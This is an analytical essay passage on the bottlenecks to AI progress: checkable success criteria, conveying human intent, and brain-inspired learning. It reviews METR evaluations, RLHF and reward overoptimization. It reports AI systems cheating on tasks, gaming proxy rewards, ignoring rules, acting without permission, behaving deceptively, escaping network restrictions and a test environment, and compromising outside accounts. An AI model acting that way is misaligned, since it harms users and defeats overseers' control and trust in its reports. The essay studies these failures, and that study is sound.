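On the faulty problems, a low score reflects a flaw in the tests, which may reject a correct fix they did not allow for. Contamination inflates scores, because a model may remember a solution it could not have worked out. A score that stops rising on such a test is therefore poor evidence that AI has reached a limit, even though the test has a precise standard and gives the same result every time.

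### Research questions without an answer key

Much research has no tests to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it was designed for.

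For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to rented processors. The papers' original authors then graded the two results as conference reviewers would, on a scale of 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own.

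The agents then tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and abandoned them too soon. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could. One of the human authors called this a fallacy of "proof by example".

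The agents fell short even though they had something close to a reliable check. A separate AI reviewer read their drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human authors later found most serious, though it mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to rethink the experiments.

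Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer of this kind could provide the reward for reinforcement learning, if its judgements are sound. That would make it easier to train AI to do research than the claim about checking implies. However, both papers it reviewed were bad, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything.

The agents also broke clear rules. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a program could check, and both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They acknowledged some instructions early on and later ignored them. Failures like these come from losing track of a long task, and a better definition of success would not have prevented them.

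Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. To guard against bias, they published the reviews and repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. That agent found a better set of real data but failed in most of the same ways, and it spent the whole budget in just over two days. Stronger models have appeared since. Anthropic's Fable 5 already existed, but the team could not test its full abilities because Anthropic had restricted what it could do in advanced AI research.

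In an earlier experiment by the same group, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app. This fits the idea that a clear goal helps, but building an app is also more familiar work than answering a new research question.

### What METR found about messy tasks

Much of the evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as "cleaner" than real paid work. They are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them.

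In the original March 2025 study, METR tried to measure how much this cleanliness mattered. The researchers scored tasks for messiness, based on features common in real work. A task counted as messier if, for instance, resources were limited, one mistake could have serious consequences, the situation changed while the agent was working, or other agents were involved.

They then compared each task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length alone. If the predicted rate for a one-hour task is 50% but models succeed in only 35% of attempts, the task has an excess success rate of −15 points. Messier tasks tended to have lower excess success rates, meaning that models did worse on them than on cleaner tasks of the same length. Length therefore cannot be the whole reason that messy work is harder for AI.

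Success on the messier tasks improved at a similar rate to success on the cleaner ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the level of success deserves more attention than the trend, because no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, which most resemble real work. However, the newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about current ones.

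The study is also weaker evidence for the checking claim than it first appears. METR compared tidy tasks with messy ones, but a program could score all of them.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* comes closest to an update and covers four newer models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). Another model, GPT-5.4, rated METR's tasks on about 25 features, such as whether the agent could easily check its own score and whether the task required new ideas. If easy checking helps, models should do better on tasks that allow it than the length of those tasks predicts.

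The analysis found little or no support for this. Of the features chosen beforehand for the wider test, only one had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, which was whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, and that result was borderline. The author still believes that AI is much better at some kinds of work than others, and suspects that METR's tasks are too alike to show it. The analysis also concerned whether an agent can check its work during a task, whereas the checking claim is about whether developers can score attempts during training. A model may practise a skill on thousands of checkable exercises, then use it on a task where it cannot check its work.

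### Length, context, practice and eyesight

Tasks with unclear standards usually differ from clear ones in other ways too, and each difference could explain part of the gap.

The most obvious difference between the tasks is length. The questions in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues came from papers whose researchers had worked on them for months, far longer than most of METR's tasks take. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that only about 230 tasks cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, so the types that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the results. Ten-year-old mathematics problems show that a model can solve a long-standing problem when the answer can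 be checked, though a problem can stay open for ten years without anybody working on it for that long.

Messy work also tends to depend on context, such as earlier conversations or familiarity with a project. METR says a two-hour task in its collection is best understood as one a new employee could do in two hours. On a few jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One of these jobs, adding simple comments to ten files, took the maintainers under five minutes, but the models failed in all 30 attempts. The job was simple to describe, but the models seemed to struggle mainly with understanding how the software fitted together.

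It is hard to separate the effect of practice on similar tasks from the effect of having work that can be checked. METR has suggested that models do especially well on one set of programming tasks either because the tasks have precise, checkable specifications or because developers already train on similar ones. These may be the same explanation, because developers can produce practice tasks in large numbers when a program can mark them. A shortage of practice in other fields may therefore result from a shortage of checks.

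Poor vision can limit AI models even when success is clearly defined. When METR's researchers applied their method to other fields, the time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw poorly. They did badly at tasks such as clicking the right button, for example.

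The widest gap in the evidence is between Fable 5's score of 87.8% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath and its score of 15.8% on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. People have to judge those projects, which seems to fit the claim that AI does worse when success is harder to check. But some of the projects involve architecture or animation, where a model with poor visual ability would do badly even if the client had specified every detail.

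### Whether the gap is growing

If AI handles shorter tasks when success is unclear but improves at the same rate as when it is clear, the delay between the two stays constant, whereas slower improvement makes the delay grow. Suppose that a model can handle eight-hour tasks when success is clear and one-hour tasks when it is not, and that both lengths double every four months. The length for unclear tasks is three doublings behind, so it reaches any given level 12 months later. If it doubles only every eight months, it will reach 2.8 hours after a year, 18 months after the length for clear tasks did, and the delay will keep growing.

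The table shows, in percentage points, how far test scores exceeded merge rates in METR's study of maintainers and how quickly that gap grew from one model to the next. A negative growth figure means the gap was shrinking.

| Patches compared | Average gap | Growth of the gap per year | Standard error of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, without adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
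| Only models that were the best available at release | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Only the scikit-learn project | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Only the Sphinx project | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |

Test scores exceed merge rates by 18.3 to 34.9 points in all five rows, but the growth of the gap varies from strongly positive to negative. In three rows, including the main one, the growth estimate is smaller than about twice its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The second row is less convincing than it looks because it leaves out the adjustment, which makes the gap grow automatically, since models as good as the human programmers would still have only 68% of their patches accepted while their test scores could rise to 100%. METR treats the result as weak evidence that merge rates are improving more slowly than test scores. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

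In its earlier study, METR saw the model make decent but incomplete progress on tasks such as documentation. It thought performance on such work might be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point. It said much would depend on whether AI judges could provide useful rewards where no exact test exists.

The answer can also depend on how improvement is measured. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the score rose from 13% for GPT-5 Pro to 87.8% for Fable 5. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge freelance work, rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, also with Fable 5. The gap between the two tests widened from about 10 percentage points to 72, but the ratio between the scores hardly changed, because the FrontierMath score grew 6.8-fold and the Remote Labor Index score 6.3-fold. The 6.8 figure is approximate because Epoch corrected the FrontierMath problems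 between the two results. By either measure, models improved at work that people had to judge, which is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the checking claim.

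## The argument that AI cannot be useful until it can be told what people want

A model can be good at a kind of work and still do it in a way its user would have forbidden. According to the intent claim, the difficulty of telling AI what people want is the main obstacle to making it capable. Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for a version of this in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He was discussing safety and meant the argument to be partly reassuring. If nobody can build a capable system without first learning how to give it the right goals, people are less likely to accidentally build one with the wrong goals.

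### A robot that removes dust

Suppose an engineer wants a robot that cleans houses as well as a human cleaner. She trains it in simulation by reinforcement learning, so she has to write code that decides when the robot earns a reward. She starts with the obvious rule and gives a higher reward for less dust. The robot learns to throw out dusty valuables and to rip open the sofa cushions to reach the dust inside. She then adds a rule about what the robot may throw away, but no short piece of code fully distinguishes rubbish from things people want to keep.

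Nobody would want this robot, so the engineer has to wait for better ways of conveying goals. Garfinkel mentions two that AI safety researchers were already developing. In one, people rate the robot's behaviour and a program learns to predict their ratings. In the other, a program infers what a person cares about from how they clean. The lack of working methods like these is the bottleneck, because extra computing power would only make the robot pursue the wrong goal more thoroughly.

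Garfinkel thinks the example reflects how engineers develop most technology. He counts a system as having a goal when it is useful to explain its behaviour as an attempt to do something. The metal strip in a thermostat cuts the current at a certain temperature, which makes the thermostat both act as though it were trying to keep the room's temperature steady and able to do so. A system trained by reinforcement learning starts out acting almost at random, and the same rewards then shape both what it seems to be trying to do and how well it does it.

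He therefore rejects the view, which he attributes to earlier writers, that AI will grow more capable regardless of progress in setting its goals, so researchers must learn to set them before it becomes dangerous. If AI's abilities depend on that progress, they cannot get so far ahead of it. Lempel asked whether this was true only because a cleaning robot has such a narrow job. Garfinkel imagined adding shopping, email and even planning military invasions to the robot's duties, and saw no reason why a wider range of tasks would separate progress on goals from progress on abilities.

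The argument depends heavily on what "capable" means. Garfinkel describes systems that people would regard as highly capable and would want to deploy, but a system could meet one of these conditions without the other. A robot trained with a bad reward could be very good at finding every speck of dust in a house and still not be something people would want to use. If a better reward could quickly redirect its skills with doors, furniture and stairs, the bad reward would have delayed a usable product but not most of the robot's abilities.

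### The city planner

In a written discussion after the interview, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel suggested that the cleaning robot's engineer would probably notice her mistake before the simulated robot had even learned to operate a door knob.

He also considered a system that plans cities, a harder case he took from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Nobody can write a formula for a good city, and a hundred examples of well-planned cities would be too few for the system to learn by imitation. Developers would again need better ways to convey goals, but faults in a city plan are much harder to see than a torn cushion.

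Garfinkel concedes that this could lead to what he calls an "unhappy valley". Methods might improve until the system seems to do roughly what a human planner would. A city would then start using it, even though the system's goals still differed from the city's in ways nobody had noticed. Lempel's version of the point is that methods that work 99% of the time may be good enough for a developer to release a product but not good enough to make it safe.

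One reader objected that a system could look fine throughout training and reveal a flaw in its goals only once it had become extremely powerful. Garfinkel replied that for this to happen, promising methods would have to produce terrible systems, and people would have to miss the problem until it was too late. He doubted both, because he expected developers to train many systems of intermediate ability over several years. If their methods tended to produce deceptive systems, some failed or harmless deceptions should appear first. This argument depends on progress being gradual and on developers acting on the warnings.

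The argument also assumes that developers want what users want. The owner of a cleaning robot will complain about torn cushions, but a company that recommends videos may profit from a system that keeps people watching longer than they want. The company has conveyed its own goal to the system, so it has no reason to delay the product. Garfinkel himself allows for a more extreme case, in which someone who wants to cause destruction trains a system that no ordinary developer would use.

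### Whether goals and abilities are separate

The older picture draws on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) states the thesis, with some caveats, in *The Superintelligent Will*. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates it with an alien who offers a million dollars for every paperclip people make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, and a machine that cared only about paperclips could reason the same way.

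The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against inferring from it the much stronger claim that intelligence and motivation will have almost no relationship in practice. Garfinkel accepts the possibility, and told Lempel and colleagues that he disagrees with people who think a sufficiently clever machine would know better than to make paperclips. But he disputes any forecast based on counting possible designs. He points out that most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open, but nobody expects engineers to build them that way.

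Garfinkel also accepts that goals and abilities can be separated to some degree. Adding a minus sign in the right place might turn Deep Blue into a program that tries to lose at chess, and it might be fairly good at losing. A reader of the written discussion thought GPT-3, which OpenAI had just introduced, was a more serious exception, because its developers seemed to have created the ability first and left the goals for later. Garfinkel answered that, in his loose sense of the word, GPT-3 did have a goal, which was to produce text that would not look surprising on the internet. Getting it to write better novels than people do would mean changing both its goal and its abilities, and nobody can write a formula for the quality of a novel.

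The same reader pointed out that close links between goals and abilities could make matters worse. Developers might know exactly which goals they wanted but be able to build powerful systems only if those systems had other goals. They would then have to refrain from building them, so there would again be a deadline. Garfinkel replied that developers have strong commercial reasons to move beyond hand-written rewards, and that no sane person would knowingly release a system likely to destroy them.

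If Garfinkel is right, systems with badly chosen goals should be poor at most things people care about, and each new generation should follow its users' wishes better as it becomes more capable. If goals and abilities are largely separate, a little extra training should change a model's goals without adding much to its abilities. New models should also sometimes be more capable than the previous ones but worse at following instructions.

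### Learning goals from comparisons

Researchers had a partial solution to the dust problem before Garfinkel's interview. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-written reward with one fitted to people's choices. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
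2. A reward model, which is a neural network, learns to predict these choices.
3. The system trains to earn a high score from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies more clips to compare.

The reward model gives every moment in a clip a score, and R is the total for the clip. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A totals 3 and B totals 2, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. The penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so training changes the scores more when they pick B. The scores are learned from these choices, so nobody has to write down what makes a clip good. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which stops a single mistaken choice from having too much influence.

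On eight simulated robot tasks with a known reward, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning after 700 comparisons made by a program that knew the reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as the program's, depending on the task. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. In Q*bert, the system never learned to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

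The method was most impressive where no reward existed. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that also published Garfinkel's interview, describes how people taught a simulated robot to do backflips in about an hour. They made about 900 comparisons, each time choosing which of two movements looked more like a backflip. A backflip is hard to define in code but easy to recognise, so people could convey the goal without specifying it.

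OpenAI later applied the approach to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues had people write example answers and rank GPT-3's answers, then trained new versions of GPT-3 on both. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the training on human preferences used less than 2% as much computing power as pretraining.

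A small amount of training to convey goals did more for users than a hundredfold increase in model size, which is strong evidence that conveying goals was a bottleneck on usefulness. But the result counts against the idea that AI cannot gain abilities until its goals are clear. OpenAI described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, and that little training could hardly have created most of them.

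### When a system pushes a proxy too far

A reward model is a measurable proxy for what people want, and a system that trains against it will learn to exploit its mistakes. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the human comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies.

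Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated objective without achieving its purpose, and it may get worse as systems improve. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues give the example of a program rewarded for its score in a video game. If the program finds a glitch that produces enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch instead of playing the game as its programmers intended. A less capable program might never find the glitch and would keep playing properly. Taylor and colleagues point out that learning systems are attractive because they can find solutions nobody thought of, so developers cannot simply remove that ability.

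Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people, because the experiment needed an enormous number of judgements. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then either selected answers that the smaller models scored highly or trained a language model to produce such answers. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

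The simplest way to use a proxy is to generate n answers and keep the one it scores highest. For this method, the true score followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It depends on the number of answers, n, with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The unselected answers have a true score of 0. The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. The table uses made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

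| Answers the proxy chooses from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

Choosing from 16 answers captures most of the possible gain, but choosing from a million loses more than half of it. The formula for reinforcement learning replaces the second d with ln d, but the true score still rises and then falls.

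Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave better results before the decline began. Gao and colleagues found no sign that a larger language model exploited the same proxy more. This differs from what Taylor and colleagues' work would suggest, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. Their "true" score also came from a model, so the experiment shows how one proxy fails to match another and may miss things people would object to.

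The curve is a more exact version of Garfinkel's unhappy valley. At first, optimizing harder for an imperfect goal makes the system more useful, so the developer has good reason to continue. Past the peak, the system becomes less useful, but the developer's own measure still shows progress.

### What developers have added since

Developers still use human comparisons but have changed how they collect and apply them. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, used a model to judge which of two answers better followed a written list of principles, so people no longer had to compare every pair for harmfulness. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, showed that developers can fit the preference formula to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. More recent methods use judges that reason before they decide, lists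 of criteria that change, and automatic checks for mathematics and code.

These methods have made models much better at understanding requests. Garfinkel predicted this, telling Lempel and colleagues that a system trained on people's responses to commands or on their feedback would learn the common-sense meaning of a command instead of a disastrously literal one. A present-day model would probably spare the cushions without being told to.

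But all these methods still train against a proxy for what people want, such as automatic tests for working software or a list of principles for good conduct. A system can also understand a request and still not carry it out faithfully, and recent problems have mostly been of this kind.

### A time horizon that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of scoring those attempts gave 71 hours.

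Part of this range comes from the limits of the test. METR has few tasks longer than about 20 hours, so the two higher figures depend heavily on extrapolation, and METR did not consider its estimates robust. The number of cheating attempts could therefore be much smaller than the range suggests.

The lowest figure is probably the best guide for someone who wants the work done, because an attempt that only appears to succeed has little value. But it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether it could have, so the difficulty of getting a model to do what people intend also makes its ability harder to measure.

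A vague request sometimes explains a client's disappointment with a freelance project, but it cannot explain the model's cheating, because METR's tasks are well specified.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, from Digital Trends, reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits its users set. It could continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also explained what it had done less reliably. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did.

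GPT-6.1 Astra did improve on a closely related fault, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Earlier models often stopped before finishing a task, and Astra did this less. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it is still difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. If the literacy charity asks an assistant to prepare a letter to its donors, a lazy assistant leaves it half written, and an overeager one finishes it and sends it to everybody before the trustees have read it.

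Garfinkel's view that goals and abilities take shape together fits this case well, because greater persistence seems to have affected both. It made the model more able to finish its work, but it may also have made the model less likely to respect the limits on that work. A developer facing such a trade-off can end up with a more capable model that it does not want to release.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after scrapping the earlier version. OpenAI said that the new model followed users' directions more closely when making slides, documents and spreadsheets. That is progress in telling AI what people want, but following directions for a spreadsheet is different from asking before taking an unauthorised step, so the claim does not show that OpenAI had fixed the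 fault that stopped the earlier release.

According to the Russian-language technology site InfoCity, in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards around GPT-6.2 Astra by expanding its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests. The model had reached OpenAI's "critical" risk level for cybersecurity, and was the company's first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Such safeguards allow a company to release a model before its goals are fully trustworthy.

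### A limit on building or a limit on release

The evidence suggests that difficulty conveying what people want mainly limits the use and release of capable systems. OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided to hold it back, and the tests that led to the decision also showed that the model was better at complex tasks. GPT-3 likewise had most of its abilities before OpenAI found a good way to direct them. If the intent claim meant that nobody could create such abilities before they could convey what people want, both models would be counterexamples.

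Poor control can still slow development. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and some other uses of its most capable systems after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. Bloomberg describes the pause in training as brief and reports that OpenAI resumed only after it had cut off the models' internet access. OpenAI could therefore continue development by restricting what the models could reach, without solving the problem of their goals. This restriction may limit training, because a model without internet access has fewer chances to practise tasks that depend on it. A company that cannot release a model also loses revenue and the chance to learn from how people use it. So far, though, the known delays have lasted weeks or months.

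The limit on building may be more serious for work such as city planning, because people may be unable to tell which of two plans is better. But that is a shortage of good judgements, which is also the problem in the checking claim, so it gives the intent claim little independent support.

Garfinkel's conclusion that there is no outside deadline has held up only partly. As he expected, OpenAI noticed faults in GPT-6.1 Astra and chose not to release it. But the model became capable before OpenAI had better ways to control it, and some faults have caused harm before anyone stopped them. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment, compromised outside accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents were still being tested, so delaying their release would not have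 prevented the damage.

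## The view that the missing piece is an understanding of how the brain learns

People learn to talk, cook and run charities without anyone scoring thousands of their attempts. Some researchers conclude from this that the brain has something AI lacks, but they disagree about what it is. It could be the way the brain learns, meaning the rule by which experience changes the connections between nerve cells. It could be particular abilities, such as learning throughout life or understanding how objects behave. Or it could be the drives people are born with, such as hunger, curiosity and the wish for approval.

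Developers would do different work depending on which of these views they accept. Those who want to use the brain's learning method have to wait for neuroscientists to find it, whereas those who think AI lacks a particular ability might build it in a way no brain uses. If the drives matter most, AI lacks a good set of objectives, so the argument about the brain becomes one about goals.

### What AI has borrowed from the brain

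Most possible designs for a learning machine would not be intelligent. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, therefore argued that researchers should study the human brain, the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. Writing from DeepMind, they expected this to provide ideas for new algorithms and evidence about which existing ones deserve more effort. If an algorithm performs poorly in a computer but neuroscientists find that the brain relies on it, engineers have a reason to keep working on it. Hassabis and his colleagues did not want to copy individual nerve cells, and they treated resemblance to biology as a guide rather than a requirement.

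AI had already borrowed a good deal by then:

| Finding about animals | What AI researchers built |
|---|---|
| Some cells in the visual system respond to simple features, and others combine their signals | Convolutional networks, which recognise images |
| Animals learn to respond to a signal that only predicts another signal | Temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning |
| The hippocampus, a memory area, replays recent experiences during rest | Experience replay, which helped a DeepMind system learn Atari games |
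| Some connections become harder to change after learning | Elastic weight consolidation, which reduces forgetting |

Temporal-difference learning started from experiments on conditioning. An animal that has learned that a bell means food can also learn to respond to a light that comes before the bell, even if food never follows the light directly. In the computer version, a system learns from prediction errors, like the agent in Gershman's framework. A chess program might estimate its chance of winning at 50%, then at 80% one move later. It can use that 30-point rise as feedback before the game ends. Neuroscientists later found that some of the brain's dopamine cells respond in much the same way.

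A learner that can predict the final result well does not have to wait for it, which weakens the checking claim a little. If attendance in the first month predicted who would be reading three years later, a system running the literacy charity could learn from changes in attendance. Somebody would still have to follow some participants for three years to check the prediction. Adam Marblestone, a scientist who once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team, told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that developers train language models without such predictions of long-run reward. He was surprised that their simpler method works.

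In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador, Escola and 25 colleagues, including Marblestone and Yann LeCun, call for neuroscience to guide AI again. They argue that abstract thought is a recent addition to much older skills of seeing, moving and coping with surprises, so most of the work of building general AI is matching animals' abilities. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial beaver would pass if observers could not tell its dam-building from a real beaver's. In 2023 no system was close to passing.

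Language models have since developed in the opposite order. They have proved conjectures that had been open for ten years, while roboticists still struggle to reproduce the beaver's skills. Zador and colleagues may still be right about machines that have to act in the physical world, but language models learned to do advanced intellectual work without first acquiring an animal's skills.

Zador and colleagues acknowledge a second weakness in the record of borrowing, which is that AI researchers have mostly used findings that were decades old. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out how cells in a cat's visual system respond to images, but modern convolutional networks came decades later. Zador and colleagues blame the lack of people trained in both neuroscience and AI. Engineers may instead have needed only a few broad ideas from the brain and found the rest by experiment. Even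 the Transformer's debt to the brain is uncertain. The 2023 paper says that attention in the brain loosely inspired the design, but Marblestone later wrote, in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, that it owes little to the brain.

Engineers often say that nobody builds better planes by studying birds. Zador and colleagues reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that an engineer who wanted a machine to fly through a forest and land on a branch would be wise to do so now. This reply is strongest if the goal is to reproduce what animals do. A developer who only wants the intellectual work done may be content with a system that lacks animals' other abilities, just as an airliner is useful even though it can't land on a branch.

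### How much a child learns from how little

The best evidence that brains learn differently is how little language they need. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of about 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

Since 2023, the BabyLM contest has asked researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words. The organisers reported that the first year's winning design outscored models trained on trillions of words. This suggests that much of the gap in learning grammar came from how developers trained their models, and that developers could narrow it without discovering how the brain works. It does not mean that a model could learn programming or medicine from so little text, because the tests mainly covered grammar and basic understanding. Many entrants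 tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy material first, which mostly did not help.

The 2024 winner was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanked-out words. The organisers found that entries that used more computing power tended to score higher. Reading the same text many times can therefore partly make up for having less of it, though children do not hear everything from their childhood repeated. For 2025, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the material.

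Counting words also leaves out most of what a child takes in. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with about 2 megabytes of visual information reaching the brain every second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = about 115 trillion bytes

That is at least as much as the text used to train Llama 3, about 60 trillion bytes at four bytes per token. By this count the child has plenty of data, though not much of it is language. But children blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so plentiful visual data cannot be the whole explanation.

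Brains use far less energy too. Zador and colleagues say that training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. The same energy would run a brain for about 5,700 years. However, an inefficient training method can still be worthwhile, because a developer can train a model once and copy it any number of times, while every child has to start again.

Language models are therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI cannot progress without the brain's learning method. Developers made up for poor learning efficiency with more data and computing power, which were, in the terms of the laboratory example, substitutes for a more efficient method. A method that needed half as many examples would have helped about as much as doubling the data, and developers chose to get more data because they knew how to.

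More data can make up for inefficient learning only where more data is available. If learning efficiency still matters, AI should do worst where examples are scarce, such as in controlling a robot or working with one company's unusual software. The models' failures on METR's own software fit this prediction. Developers may also run short of good text, which would make a more efficient learning method much more valuable than it has been so far.

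### Learning after training ends

Researchers can call for particular abilities without claiming that the brain's method is the only way to get them. Demis Hassabis is the most prominent example. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, a forum post, collects his statements from 2025. In January he listed reasoning, long-term memory, the ability to invent hypotheses, and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a plan into steps and those steps into smaller ones. He asked whether a machine that can play Go could also have invented it, or whether a machine could have reached relativity from what Einstein knew. On a DeepMind podcast later that year, he added continual learning and world models.

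In the same January interview, Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years, and in 2026 he still predicted 2028 or 2029. According to the forum post, this is hard to reconcile with his list, because researchers have worked on most of these problems for decades. Papers on hierarchical planning by reinforcement learning go back to the early 1990s. But a problem's age is weak evidence about how long it will last, because an old problem can be solved quickly once other parts of a system improve, as happened with the Turing test.

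Continual learning is difficult because training a network on something new can overwrite what it knew before, a fault called catastrophic forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation deals with it by attaching a kind of spring to each parameter:

total penalty = penalty on the new task + k × (new value − old value)²

The stiffness k is high for parameters that mattered to the old task. Suppose a parameter has an old value of 0, and the penalty on the new task is (value − 1)², so the new task alone would move it to 1. The total penalty is lowest at 1 / (1 + k). With k = 0 the parameter moves to 1, and with k = 9 it moves only to 0.1. Learning the new task then has to rely on parameters that matter little to the old one.

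Large language models still forget old knowledge when they learn new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then gave it questions from an older test. Its score fell by 89% when they adjusted all its parameters, but by only 11% when they adjusted just a small set of memory slots that the model used unusually heavily for the new facts. The model learned the new facts equally well both ways. This is encouraging, but adding facts is easier than learning a job over several years.

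Models can also learn during a task without changing their parameters, by keeping earlier text or their own notes in their input. GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games this way, so the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for long-term memory storage does not mean that such systems cannot learn anything new. But notes are a poor replacement for practice. An experienced driver does not reread a year's worth of notes at every junction, and a system that had to reread its notes for each decision would get slower as its experience grew.

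### Models of the physical world, and minds with parts

A world model predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. LeCun has long argued that AI needs one and that language models will not provide it. In September 2026, according to the French outlet Alliancy, he called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

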